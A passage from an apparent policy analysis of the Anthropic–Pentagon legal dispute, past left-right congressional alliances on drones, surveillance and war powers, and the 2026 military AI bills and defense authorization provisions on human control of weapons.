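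Either brief could lead a judge to lift the label, but their arguments could lead to different outcomes in another case. Suppose a later administration blacklists a drone maker for refusing to add a step in which a person approves each shot. The officers' argument would protect that firm too, since the government would again be punishing a company without a legal basis. The theologians' argument depends on what the company refused to do, so it would not protect the drone maker. The free-speech groups, the trade associations and the taxpayers' foundation make arguments that, like the officers', protect the right to refuse whatever the refusal is about.

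Only one brief treated military targeting as the legal problem. The Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the Tech Justice Law Project filed it in California in support of neither party. They argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude was illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether targets were lawful, and accused the department and Anthropic of "already jointly committing war crimes". They thought Anthropic's two red lines missed the main danger, because Claude was already helping people choose targets in Iran. Access Now later signed Amnesty's call for a halt. But Anthropic had sued over the label and the bans, so Lin could decide the case without considering whether any strike was legal.

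### What the judges took from the briefs

Judge Lin quoted two amicus briefs in her free-speech ruling, one from trade associations on frozen partnerships and one from 38 AI employees on how the government's actions discouraged professional debate. Both supported her finding that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking out. The government did not dispute that point, so the briefs did not decide the outcome.

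The statutory arguments came closer to the judges' reasoning. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had told Lin that Section 3252 concerns secret threats, not vendors who bargain in good faith. Lin later read the law the same way, and Henderson also decided that Congress had not authorised the label under the other statute. The briefs may have influenced the judges, but this agreement does not show that they did. Lin's passage on the definition does not cite Rozenshtein, and Anthropic had itself argued that the label exceeded the Pentagon's authority.

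Neither court adopted the free-speech groups' most ambitious theory, that designing Claude is a form of speech. Lin relied on Anthropic's public criticism of the government and did not decide its other speech theories. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy, but treated the refusal as a business matter. The theory may have been awkward for Anthropic. It treats Claude's behaviour as expressing the company's values, and the majority ruled against Anthropic partly because it builds those values into the model.

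The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit admitted eight amicus briefs in the same April order that denied Anthropic's emergency request. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with the military's AI supply during a war. Support from former service secretaries and national security officials did not outweigh the court's concern about the military's supply, although they were the filers best placed to reassure a court about security. In October, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, the theologians, former officials and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, urged the full court to rehear the case.

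### What a final victory would change

If Anthropic wins both cases, the label and the bans will disappear, and other suppliers will have less reason to fear punishment for refusing a contract term. But the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude or accept either of Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and her March order allowed it to move to other companies.

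Even if Anthropic won, the government could still build autonomous weapons. The drone attack in the valley would be as legal as before, and so would a strike on a target that Claude had suggested and an officer had approved in seconds. A ruling for Anthropic would therefore bind the government but would not affect any of the four levels of influence on weapons policy, except that the lawsuits have helped keep the issue in public discussion.

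The indirect effects of the D.C. Circuit's ruling could be larger than the direct ones. A supplier that can safely refuse has some bargaining power, especially if several refuse at once, though Anthropic's rivals did not refuse in 2026. If the ruling stands, a company that refuses could lose its place in other contractors' military work as well as its own contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the decision widened what can count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

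A loss for Anthropic would probably weaken companies' resistance more than a win would restrain weapons. Anthropic's limits were only promises in a contract with one buyer, and later management could drop them. Only a directive or a statute could apply them generally, and some senators introduced bills that spring to do so.

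## Earlier votes in Congress that joined left and right

Such a statute would need votes from both parties. Before the 2026 AI bills, progressives and libertarian-leaning Republicans had voted together for more than a decade to limit drone killings, warrantless surveillance and wars that Congress had not authorised. They could usually force a debate and sometimes won a majority, but their proposals rarely became law.

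### Drones and phone records in 2013

On March 6, 2013, Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, began a filibuster to delay the vote on John Brennan, President Obama's nominee to run the CIA. Paul wanted the administration to rule out killing Americans with drones on American soil. Attorney General Eric Holder had written that military force at home might be lawful in "extraordinary circumstances" such as the attack on Pearl Harbor. Paul held the floor for 12 hours and 48 minutes, according to The Washington Times (2013).

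Mother Jones' *Republican Senator Filibusters Obama’s CIA Nominee Over Drones* (2013) listed eight senators who joined Rand Paul's filibuster. Seven were Republicans, including Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio. The only Democrat, Ron Wyden of Oregon, still planned to vote for the nominee, John Brennan. The left-wing antiwar group Code Pink took flowers to Paul's office.

The next day Holder sent Paul a short letter on whether the president could use an armed drone to kill an American who was on American soil and not engaged in combat. "The answer to that question is no," Holder wrote (GBH, 2013). The Senate then confirmed Brennan by 63 to 34. Thirteen Republicans voted for him, and only three members of the Democratic caucus, Patrick Leahy, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders, voted against.

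Paul clearly influenced the letter, since Holder answered Paul's question within a day. But the concession was small, because Holder did not define "engaged in combat" and the government had never carried out such a strike at home.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In July, two Michigan representatives, the libertarian Republican Justin Amash and the progressive Democrat John Conyers, proposed an amendment to the defense spending bill that would have cut off money for collecting the records of people who were not under investigation. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record (2013), one supporter warned that the records could show when someone called "the local Tea Party or ACLU affiliate".

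The House rejected the amendment by 217 to 205, so seven members changing sides would have reversed the result. Ninety-four Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for it, while 134 Republicans and 83 Democrats voted against, as the Associated Press reported in a story carried by TheBlaze (2013). Most Democrats therefore voted against their own president's programme. LegBranch's *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* found that liberals were more likely to support the amendment, and no evidence of a partisan divide.

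### Warrants for Section 702 searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. These included messages to and from Americans, which the FBI could search. Reformers wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching them for an American's communications.

On April 12, 2024, the House voted 212 to 212 on an amendment to require a warrant for searching data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for Americans' communications. The vote was a tie, so the amendment failed. It was supported by 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats and opposed by 86 Republicans, including Speaker Mike Johnson, and 126 Democrats. Congress then renewed the law for two years without a warrant requirement. In January 2025, a federal court released a ruling that some of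 these warrantless searches had violated the Constitution, but Congress did not change the law that year.

When the law came up for renewal in April 2026, opponents of a warrant requirement blocked an attempt to add one before the bill reached the floor, according to Legis1. Republican defections had already defeated extensions of five years and 18 months. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191 with what the Cato Institute (2026) called "no meaningful reforms". But the two chambers agreed only on a 45-day extension, which the House passed by 261 to 111. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that, in return, Wyden had gotten the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to agree to seek the release of a secret court opinion.

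Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. In early June, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension. On June 11, the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218, with 19 Republicans joining nearly every Democrat in opposition, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026). That vote also needed a two-thirds majority. The law expired the next day.

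Surveillance did not stop when the law expired, because the law let existing court orders remain in effect until they ended. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection could continue until March 17, 2027. The alliance had helped end a major surveillance law, at least for a time, but had not won a warrant requirement. It is also hard to know how much the law's expiration was due to the alliance and how much to Pulte's appointment.

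### Yemen and Iran

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 allows Congress to order American forces out of a conflict it has not authorised. Congress can do this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto, or with a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. Most lawyers think a concurrent resolution cannot bind a president, because the Supreme Court ruled against similar measures in 1983.

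The table shows the main votes.

| Date | Subject | Vote, in favour first | Republicans in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Yemen | Senate 56–41 | 7 | House leaders prevented a vote |
| March–April 2019 | Yemen | Senate 54–46, House 247–175 | 7 and 16 | Trump vetoed it; override failed |
| February–March 2020 | Iran | Senate 55–45, House 227–186 | 8 and 6 | Trump vetoed it; override failed |
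| March 2026 | Iran | House 212–219 | 2 | Failed |
| June 2026 | Iran | House 215–208, Senate 50–48 | 4 and 4 | Passed both chambers; not binding |
| July 2026 | Iran | House 214–208 | 4 | Passed the House |
| September 2026 | Iran | Senate 49–50 | 4 | Failed |
| November 2026 | Iran | Senate 48–51 | 3 | Failed |

The Yemen resolutions would have ended American support for the Saudi-led war there. Their chief Senate sponsors were Bernie Sanders and Mike Lee, a conservative Republican from Utah. The 2020 resolution on Iran followed the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

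The 2026 majorities for ending the war with Iran differed from the coalition on phone records. Nearly all the votes came from Democrats, and the Republicans who joined them in June included moderates such as Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski. In the Senate, Paul was the only prominent libertarian among them. In the House, Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, both critical of foreign wars, supported the July resolution alongside Brian Fitzpatrick, a moderate.

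Two Republicans, Mitch McConnell and David McCormick, missed the Senate vote in June (Al-Monitor, 2026). If both had voted no, the vote would have tied 50–50 and the resolution would have failed. DeCamp (2026) noted in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* that Vice President Vance had already broken a tie to defeat a similar resolution on Venezuela.

Supporters and opponents both expected even a non-binding vote to matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, thought a resolution could push Trump to negotiate even if he vetoed it, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would make Iran less willing to negotiate. The United States and Iran agreed on a framework for talks in June, but there is no public evidence that the House vote caused it. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that American strikes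 resumed in July, within weeks of the Senate vote.

The alliance did repeal the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war in Iraq. In September 2025 the House voted 261 to 167 for repeal, on an amendment by Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Texas conservative. The repeal stayed in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed that December. Few people still relied on either authorisation, although the first Trump administration had cited the 2002 law to justify killing Soleimani. Congress left in place the 2001 authorisation, which presidents have used far more widely against terrorist groups.

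### The 2023 nuclear launch bill

The bill that connects these votes to AI dealt with nuclear launch decisions, which almost nobody wanted a machine to make. On April 26, 2023, the Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in the House. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, led the Senate version. The House bill gained 5 Republican and 20 Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Senate version had no Republican cosponsors, only Sanders, Merkley and Elizabeth Warren.

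The U.S. Congress' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have barred federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system" that was not under "meaningful human control", or for such a system to select or engage targets for a launch. It defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. The ban would have legally bound the president.

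The sponsors used the campaigners' phrase, but the idea was already American policy. ScheerPost's *Bipartisan US Bill Aims to Prevent AI From Launching Nuclear Weapons* (2023) explained that the bill would write into law the promise made in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The House bill never left committee.

Part of its idea became law in the NDAA for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638, as reproduced by the research group ETO, makes it American policy that using AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

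This is weaker than the 2023 bill because it declares a policy without forbidding anything, does not cut off any money, and says "should" rather than "shall". It also does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", although the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described it as directing that nuclear weapons must remain under such control. A president who let software order a launch would defy the stated policy of Congress but would not break a ban.

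In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the AI advocacy group Encode claimed credit for the provision, saying it had led a coalition and worked with the Armed Services Committees on the wording. That makes some influence plausible, but it is the group's own account, and the government already agreed with the principle. The Biden administration had repeated in October 2024 that a human should stay in the loop (Liang 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*), and Biden and Xi made their joint statement a month later.

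The fiscal 2026 act does not appear to have turned the policy into a prohibition, but the Senate committee proposed one in its fiscal 2027 draft. The 2023 bill put an idea on the agenda, and some of it was written into a statute, but the bill had not produced a binding rule by the end of 2025.

### What narrow losses changed

Counting only laws may understate the alliance's influence, because presidents sometimes changed course after a close vote. The best example is the NSA's phone-records programme. After the Amash–Conyers amendment failed, the ACLU said the programme was "on thin ice". In January 2014 Obama ordered the NSA to get a judge's approval before searching the records. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. It ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with phone companies.

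Congress also faced other pressures. Snowden's leaks had started the argument, a federal appeals court ruled the programme illegal in May 2015, and the legal authority for it expired on June 1, so Congress had to act. The 2013 vote probably helped by showing leaders that a simple renewal might fail. Amash, Paul and Sanders, three of the alliance's best-known members, voted against the new law because they thought it too weak.

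The Senate set aside an early resolution on Yemen by 55 to 44 in March 2018. That November, before either chamber had passed such a resolution, the United States stopped refuelling Saudi coalition aircraft in the air. This was a change in what the armed forces did, the fourth level of influence. But the change had other possible causes. The Saudi government's murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October had made the relationship embarrassing, and Saudi Arabia said it could refuel its own planes.

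Paul's drone filibuster is a weaker example. In May 2013 Obama announced rules requiring "near certainty" that a strike outside active war zones would not kill or injure civilians. Officials had begun drafting the rules before the 2012 election, so the filibuster cannot have prompted them. The Trump administration loosened them in 2017.

### Why the alliance seldom made law

Vetoes were the most visible obstacle. Overriding one takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the Yemen override failed in the Senate with 53 votes to 45. The alliance also tends to lose members when their own party holds the White House. Most of the senators who joined Paul in 2013 were Republicans confronting Obama, while nearly all the votes against the Iran war in 2026 came from Democrats. Trump told Republicans to kill FISA in 2024, but two years later his administration wanted to keep the law's surveillance powers.

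Party leaders in the House can also decide whether an amendment gets a vote. In December 2018 they added a clause to the rules for debating a farm bill to block a vote on Yemen for the rest of that Congress, and the House approved those rules by 206 to 203. In June 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat, said the House would approve a warrant requirement immediately if Republican leaders allowed a vote on it, according to Townhall (2026). The 2024 tie makes her claim plausible, but Republican leaders had no reason to hold the vote.

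Must-pass bills have both helped and hurt the alliance. The NDAA carried the repeal of the Iraq authorisations and the nuclear policy, which had broad support and demanded little of the Pentagon. In December 2023 congressional leaders also used the NDAA to extend Section 702 for four months. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed using the NDAA again to renew the expired law before the new Congress met. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before the new year because he expected "a very different 702" after it.

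Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reported that advocacy groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defense bill. If leaders added it anyway, members could vote against warrantless searches only by voting against the whole bill, including any limits it set on military AI.

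## The 2026 military AI bills and the defense authorization act

The limits on military AI in that defense bill began as separate proposals. From March to July 2026, members of Congress introduced at least six bills on how much a person must decide when AI helps to kill someone, and Democrats wrote nearly all of them. Senate Republicans accepted much of what the bills proposed in committee. A month later, Senate Democrats blocked the whole defense bill from reaching the floor because of the war with Iran.

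### Six bills

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first of the bills in the month that Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Her AI Guardrails Act consists almost entirely of three prohibitions. Two cover the uses Anthropic had refused to allow, autonomous killing and domestic surveillance, and the third draws on the 2023 bill on nuclear launch.

Kirsten Gillibrand of New York followed on June 2 with a broader bill. It would create a class of "high-consequence" uses, including lethal targeting, cyber operations and nuclear command, which senior officials would have to approve and report to Congress. For fully autonomous weapons, the defense secretary would have to ask Congress to pass a joint resolution of approval, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*.

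Adam Schiff of California wrote a bill that would make one named commander responsible for each engagement or class of engagements. It would also require the Pentagon to test weapons in settings with a realistic number of civilians, regardless of how it buys them. Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wrote a bill about designing weapons that commanders understand and can control. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on defense spending and defense policy, introduced their bill on June 8.

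The table draws on comparisons by Just Security and the Arms Control Association and on the House sponsors' announcement. A dash means none of these sources describes such a clause for that bill.

| Bill | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance | Waiver or exemption | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | No killing without appropriate human judgment and supervision | AI may not launch or detonate | No spying on people in the US without a legal basis | Secretary may waive the weapons rule in "extraordinary circumstances" | Justify any waiver |
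| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June 2) | Congress must vote to approve fully autonomous weapons | Limits on launch; no AI targeting | Limits on domestic use | Exempts defensive, non-lethal and semi-autonomous systems | Notify Congress, with delay allowed for security |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff, May–June) | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of them | — | Tighter than Coons–Reed | — | Log incidents and failures |
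| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly and Subramanyam, May–June) | Commanders must understand the weapon's setting | — | Tighter than Coons–Reed | — | Keep records of targeting decisions |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed, June 8) | Sort systems by the human judgment they need; test and certify | — | Least specific of the Senate bills | Exempts some supervised weapons judged "safer and more reliable" | Notify Congress, which can object |
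| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, July 17) | No intentionally lethal strike without human oversight or a human decision-maker | — | — | — | — |

The last bill is the only one of the six with a Republican among its lead sponsors, Tom Barrett of Michigan. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes it in three ways that differ in meaning. The bill would require "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", and it would have commanders retain "appropriate levels of human judgment". Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who led it, promised that a person would always remain in the loop, a standard the drone in the valley would fail even though it could meet the "appropriate levels" one.

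Three groups endorsed the House bill: the arms-control lobby Council for a Livable World, the progressive veterans' organisation Common Defense, and the antiwar coalition Win Without War. All three come from the arms-control or antiwar left, so it was Barrett, not the endorsing groups, who made the bill bipartisan.

Another Senate bill, which Kelly wrote with the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, did cross party lines. It would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the people who work with it, including in which jobs soldiers might lose skills or judgment and when AI helps. The bill would not restrict any weapons. But a person who has forgotten how to assess a target can do little to check a machine, and most of the stricter bills do not address that problem.

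### One phrase, from the Pentagon to the Senate

The 2012 directive introduced the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the 2023 revision kept it. Slotkin borrowed the phrase and added "and supervision". In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee's text directed the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and in July the House sponsors also used the phrase.

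Putting the phrase in a statute would matter even if its meaning stayed the same. Trump had just ordered a rewrite of the directive, but only Congress could remove the phrase from a statute.

Section 1647 of the committee's draft requires systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The words match the title of Kelly's bill, and the Arms Control Association reports that the committee included substantial parts of that bill and most of the Coons–Reed text. Under the definition quoted by Just Security, a commander or operator must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the setting in which the weapon operates.

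This could change the answer for the drone in the valley. Under the directive, the drone may keep hunting after jamming cuts its video link, as long as it stays within the time and area its commander set. Under the committee's text, someone must be able to step in, which is impossible once the link fails. A drone that flew home when it lost contact would probably comply, but one that kept searching probably would not, unless the Pentagon successfully argued that the rule applies to a drone's design, not to every minute of its flight.

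Under the stricter reading, section 1647 would forbid much of what Petraeus and Flanagan say is needed at the front in Ukraine, and some of the drones that analysts want for Taiwan. The Pentagon would therefore have a strong incentive to prefer the looser reading. The text does not seem to settle which reading is right, and courts would rarely have the chance to decide.

The definition is less effective for targeting software. An operator who approves forty strikes an hour, with three seconds for each, can in theory stop any of them. She could therefore satisfy a rule about the ability to intervene without having time to use that ability.

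### What the Senate text adds, and what it leaves out

The committee's rules reach beyond the directive because they also cover AI used in targeting. The Pentagon would have to:

- sort autonomous weapons and targeting systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own required level of human judgment;
- build in a way to stop the system, and a fail-safe that returns it to manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
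- review designs before development and again before fielding, with an updated legal review;
- train operators to question, override or disengage the system;
- record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository.

The text also contains Slotkin's three prohibitions. The nuclear one categorically forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It is stronger than the policy statement Congress enacted in 2024, which forbade nothing. Section 1653 separately requires regulations to keep a clear human chain of command behind every use of force.

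Some of these duties would fall on offices that have shrunk. The draft makes the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office Hegseth has halved, responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Putting the duty in law would at least give Congress grounds to ask why the office had not carried it out.

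The clearest omission is Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, so software could still help choose what a nuclear strike would hit, as long as a person ordered the launch. The text's protection against domestic surveillance is also less specific than the protections in most of the Democratic senators' own bills.

The draft sets no limit on the speed of targeting. Just Security reports that Airwars counted 17,000 targets struck by the United States and Israel in 40 days and called that pace nearly unprecedented in modern conflict. The Senate bills also do not cover sales of military AI to other countries or killings outside armed conflict, where human rights law applies instead of the law of war. They therefore would not address the American strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, which have killed more than 200 people.

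The omission most relevant to Minab is that none of the Senate bills requires a review of strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm. The incident repository may not fill this gap, because if software works as designed on a database that is seven years out of date, the people who run it could say that nothing failed. In March, House Democrats sent a letter asking whether Maven had picked the school. The letter raised the subject, which is the first level of influence, but only Democrats signed it and it got no answer. The committee's rule on keeping the data and logic behind each target would make such an inquiry easier next time, since there would be records to request.

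Alongside the call to "maximize uses" of these technologies, the committee recommended a robotics and autonomous systems command to train forces and develop doctrine, which is close to what Hegseth announced in September. Section 1647's limits are compatible with this expansion because they regulate how the Pentagon builds and uses these weapons but do not cap their number.

### Why Republicans agreed, and whether outsiders had a part

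Slotkin had expected Republicans to accept the limits, which she described as "reasonable and not overly dictatorial". According to Responsible Statecraft, she told the news site NOTUS that her language would probably be in the base text, and that a controversial measure would never have got there.

The committee then approved the bill on June 10 by 18 votes to 9. The office of the Senate Republican Leader (2026) notes that all nine votes against came from Democrats, and the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats block defense policy bill in protest of renewed Iran war* reports that nine of the committee's 13 Democrats voted no. AI provisions drafted by Democrats thus advanced mainly on Republican votes, which strongly suggests that they were not what divided the committee.

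Republicans had several reasons to accept these provisions. Much of section 1647 writes down what the Pentagon already claims to do, including the reviews in the 2023 directive. The same bill also gave them a new command and a call to expand autonomy. Vance's speech to the Air Force cadets had made the principle awkward for a Republican to oppose. None of these reasons depends on an outside coalition.

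The dates give the campaigners' case little support. Coons and Reed introduced their bill on the day the Senate subcommittees began their work, and it was in the committee's finished draft two days later. That is too fast for a text nobody had seen, so the staffs had almost certainly been negotiating beforehand, and the public bill seems to record an agreement they had already reached. The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation sent on June 3 probably came too late to affect the wording, but the faith leaders' letter of April 17 was early enough that it could have.

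The wording is the better test, and it does not favour the campaigners either. The descriptions of section 1647 include neither the approval of every target that the faith leaders called for nor the guarantee of enough time for it that the June letter called for.

The one possible exception is the committee's removal of the waiver from Slotkin's ban on autonomous killing. The faith leaders and the Center for Civilians in Conflict had complained about waivers, and the committee may have listened to them. But staff may also have combined several bills and kept the simplest version of each clause. The full committee met in closed session, so the public record doesn't show why it dropped the waiver.

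The evidence that Anthropic's refusal shaped the committee's draft is stronger than the evidence for any coalition. Two of Slotkin's three prohibitions repeat the company's two red lines, she introduced them within weeks of the clash, and they are now in the draft. In the advocacy coalition framework, the refusal would count as a shock that let legislators who already had the expertise and the seats act. Outside groups may have helped keep those legislators' attention on the subject. They reached the second level of influence, getting words into a draft, only if one credits them with the missing waiver.

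### The House version

The House Armed Services Committee took up its own bill on June 4 and approved it 44 to 12. The debates were about politically charged matters such as the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Like the Senate's, the committee's AI provisions have different aims. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists one that would speed new AI models onto Pentagon networks and another that would order an update of the policy on autonomous weapons.

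Jacobs, a California Democrat, championed that second provision, which became section 1524, and another that would set up a programme for reporting faults and security weaknesses in military AI. It is unclear whether the committee voted on either separately. Section 1524 would require a new version of Directive 3000.09 covering human responsibility, testing, training, ways for people to intervene, and auditable records. It would also extend the policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, which would bring Maven under the directive.

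Just Security considers the House version less prescriptive than the Senate's, and the House version has no outright prohibitions like Slotkin's three. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the same difference in other parts of the two bills, with the House version friendlier to industry and the Senate version sometimes more rigid.

The White House objected even to the milder text. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), dated July 21, opposed section 1524 because the Pentagon would have to measure qualities such as the degree of "human involvement", which the statement called hard to define and measure. It predicted a bureaucratic process that would delay weapons able to save American lives. The objection has some force, since a rule might count the seconds an operator looked at a screen even if she was thinking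 about something else. But the Pentagon has said since 2012 that it ensures appropriate human judgment, and officials who cannot say how they would recognise it are conceding part of their critics' case.

The statement "opposes" section 1524 but "strongly opposes" several other sections, including one that would fix the ranks of the services' top lawyers. The administration evidently objected less to section 1524 than to those provisions.

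Party conflict on the floor had little to do with AI. On June 30 the House voted down the rules for debating the defense bill, 198 to 224, after 14 Republicans joined the Democrats in a dispute over how to combine the bill with a voter eligibility measure. A second set of rules, which passed 214 to 211 on July 21, allowed 320 amendments and provided for sending the voter measure to the Senate with the defense bill (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

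The House passed the bill on July 22, 216 to 212. Seven Republicans voted no and six Democrats voted yes, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Some of the Republicans who voted no had questioned the Iran war, according to MS NOW's *Democrats turn annual defense bill into a vote on Trump's Iran war*. Thomas Massie, who had voted with Democrats to end the war, opposed the bill before the vote. The six Democrats' reasons are less clear. Nothing suggests that anyone in either group broke with their party because of section 1524, so the final vote is a very poor measure of support for limits on military AI.

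The bill by Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs appeared five days before that vote and long after the committee had finished. Given that timing, it was more a statement of what the sponsors wanted from the coming negotiations than a realistic attempt to pass a separate law.

### How the Iran war stopped the Senate bill

In the Senate, a bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans could not reach that number alone. On July 14 the motion to start debate failed by 50 to 46, essentially along party lines. Reed, who had written many of the bill's limits on AI, was among the Democrats who voted against the motion.

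The immediate cause was the war with Iran. A ceasefire had collapsed, American strikes had resumed, and Trump had told Congress that the renewed fighting gave him another 60 days before he needed its approval. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois said she would vote no unless the Senate included her amendment barring use of the bill's money for the war, in which 15 American service members had died. She had already opposed the bill in committee, where Republicans had blocked her amendments on Iran and on sending troops into American cities, as she explained in *Amid Trump’s Illegal Iran War and Continued Misuse of Our Military*.

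Senate Democrats' other reason for blocking the bill was spending. Reed told Breaking Defense (*Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran War, budget topline*, 2026) that the most practical step was to agree first on total spending, for defense and for everything else. Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had voted for the bill in committee but voted against debating it. He complained that the planned increase for defense was four times the increase for domestic programmes, and wanted the administration to argue for the war in public and say what it cost.

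Reed did not turn against the AI rules. According to Jewish Insider's *Amid Iran war concerns, Democrats pump brakes on Senate defense bill* (2026), he said he still supported provisions in the bill but could not vote to move it forward. He expected the Senate could revive it quickly "when we have the opportunity and the stars align". If he was right, the AI limits were only delayed. Voting to block funding for a war that was killing people in July could reasonably take priority over rules for weapons that would take years to field, although American forces were using AI to choose targets in that same war.

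Fourteen civil liberties and antiwar organisations, including the ACLU, the liberal pro-Israel lobby J Street and Code Pink, urged lawmakers in a letter to hold up the bill until leaders guaranteed a vote on cutting off money for the war, according to The Week's *Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defence bill over Iran war concerns* (2026). Democrats had signalled in June that they would oppose the bill together, so the letter probably strengthened a decision they had already reached. It shows that these groups put opposing the war ahead of limiting military AI, though the defense bill was the best means of doing either.

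Republicans thought the Iran argument was a pretext. In *Thune on NDAA* (2026), John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, called it the Democrats' "ostensible excuse" and accused them of taking national security hostage. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the committee, spoke of a "new low". They could point out that Congress has enacted a defense authorization for 65 years in a row, and that this one included troops' pay. King replied that the discussion would be different if Congress had authorized the war.

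### Do the waivers empty the rules?

Some people who wanted limits on military AI doubted that these bills would impose any. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who wrote a book on automated warfare, told Responsible Statecraft that calling the bills prohibitions was misleading. Gillibrand's bill could leave approval of a high-consequence use to Emil Michael, the research chief who has long pressed for more military AI. González also thought Slotkin's bill would probably be meaningless because it didn't define "appropriate", and he asked what penalty anyone would face for breaking it.

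Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association answered that the exceptions were strict because senior officials would need a credible explanation for using one. Slotkin's waiver applies only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the weapon makes no more errors than trained human operators at similar tasks. Klare conceded that a determined department would always find a way around Congress. His colleague Xiaodon Liang valued Gillibrand's bill for making the Pentagon explain itself before adopting AI for nuclear missions.

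John Ramming Chappell, one of the two CIVIC staff members who had written about the bills in Just Security, took a position between these two views. He said that waivers are common in national security laws, but that it is better to make Congress vote for an exception when a machine might kill civilians with little human involvement.

Congress usually does not act, so much depends on what each bill allows by default. Gillibrand's bill forbids a fully autonomous weapon until both chambers approve it, so the Pentagon would need a majority in each. An exemption in the Coons–Reed bill lets a supervised weapon go ahead if the secretary considers it safer than the alternatives, unless Congress objects. If the objection took the form of a joint resolution, the president could veto it, as Trump did with resolutions on Yemen and Iran, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override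 the veto.

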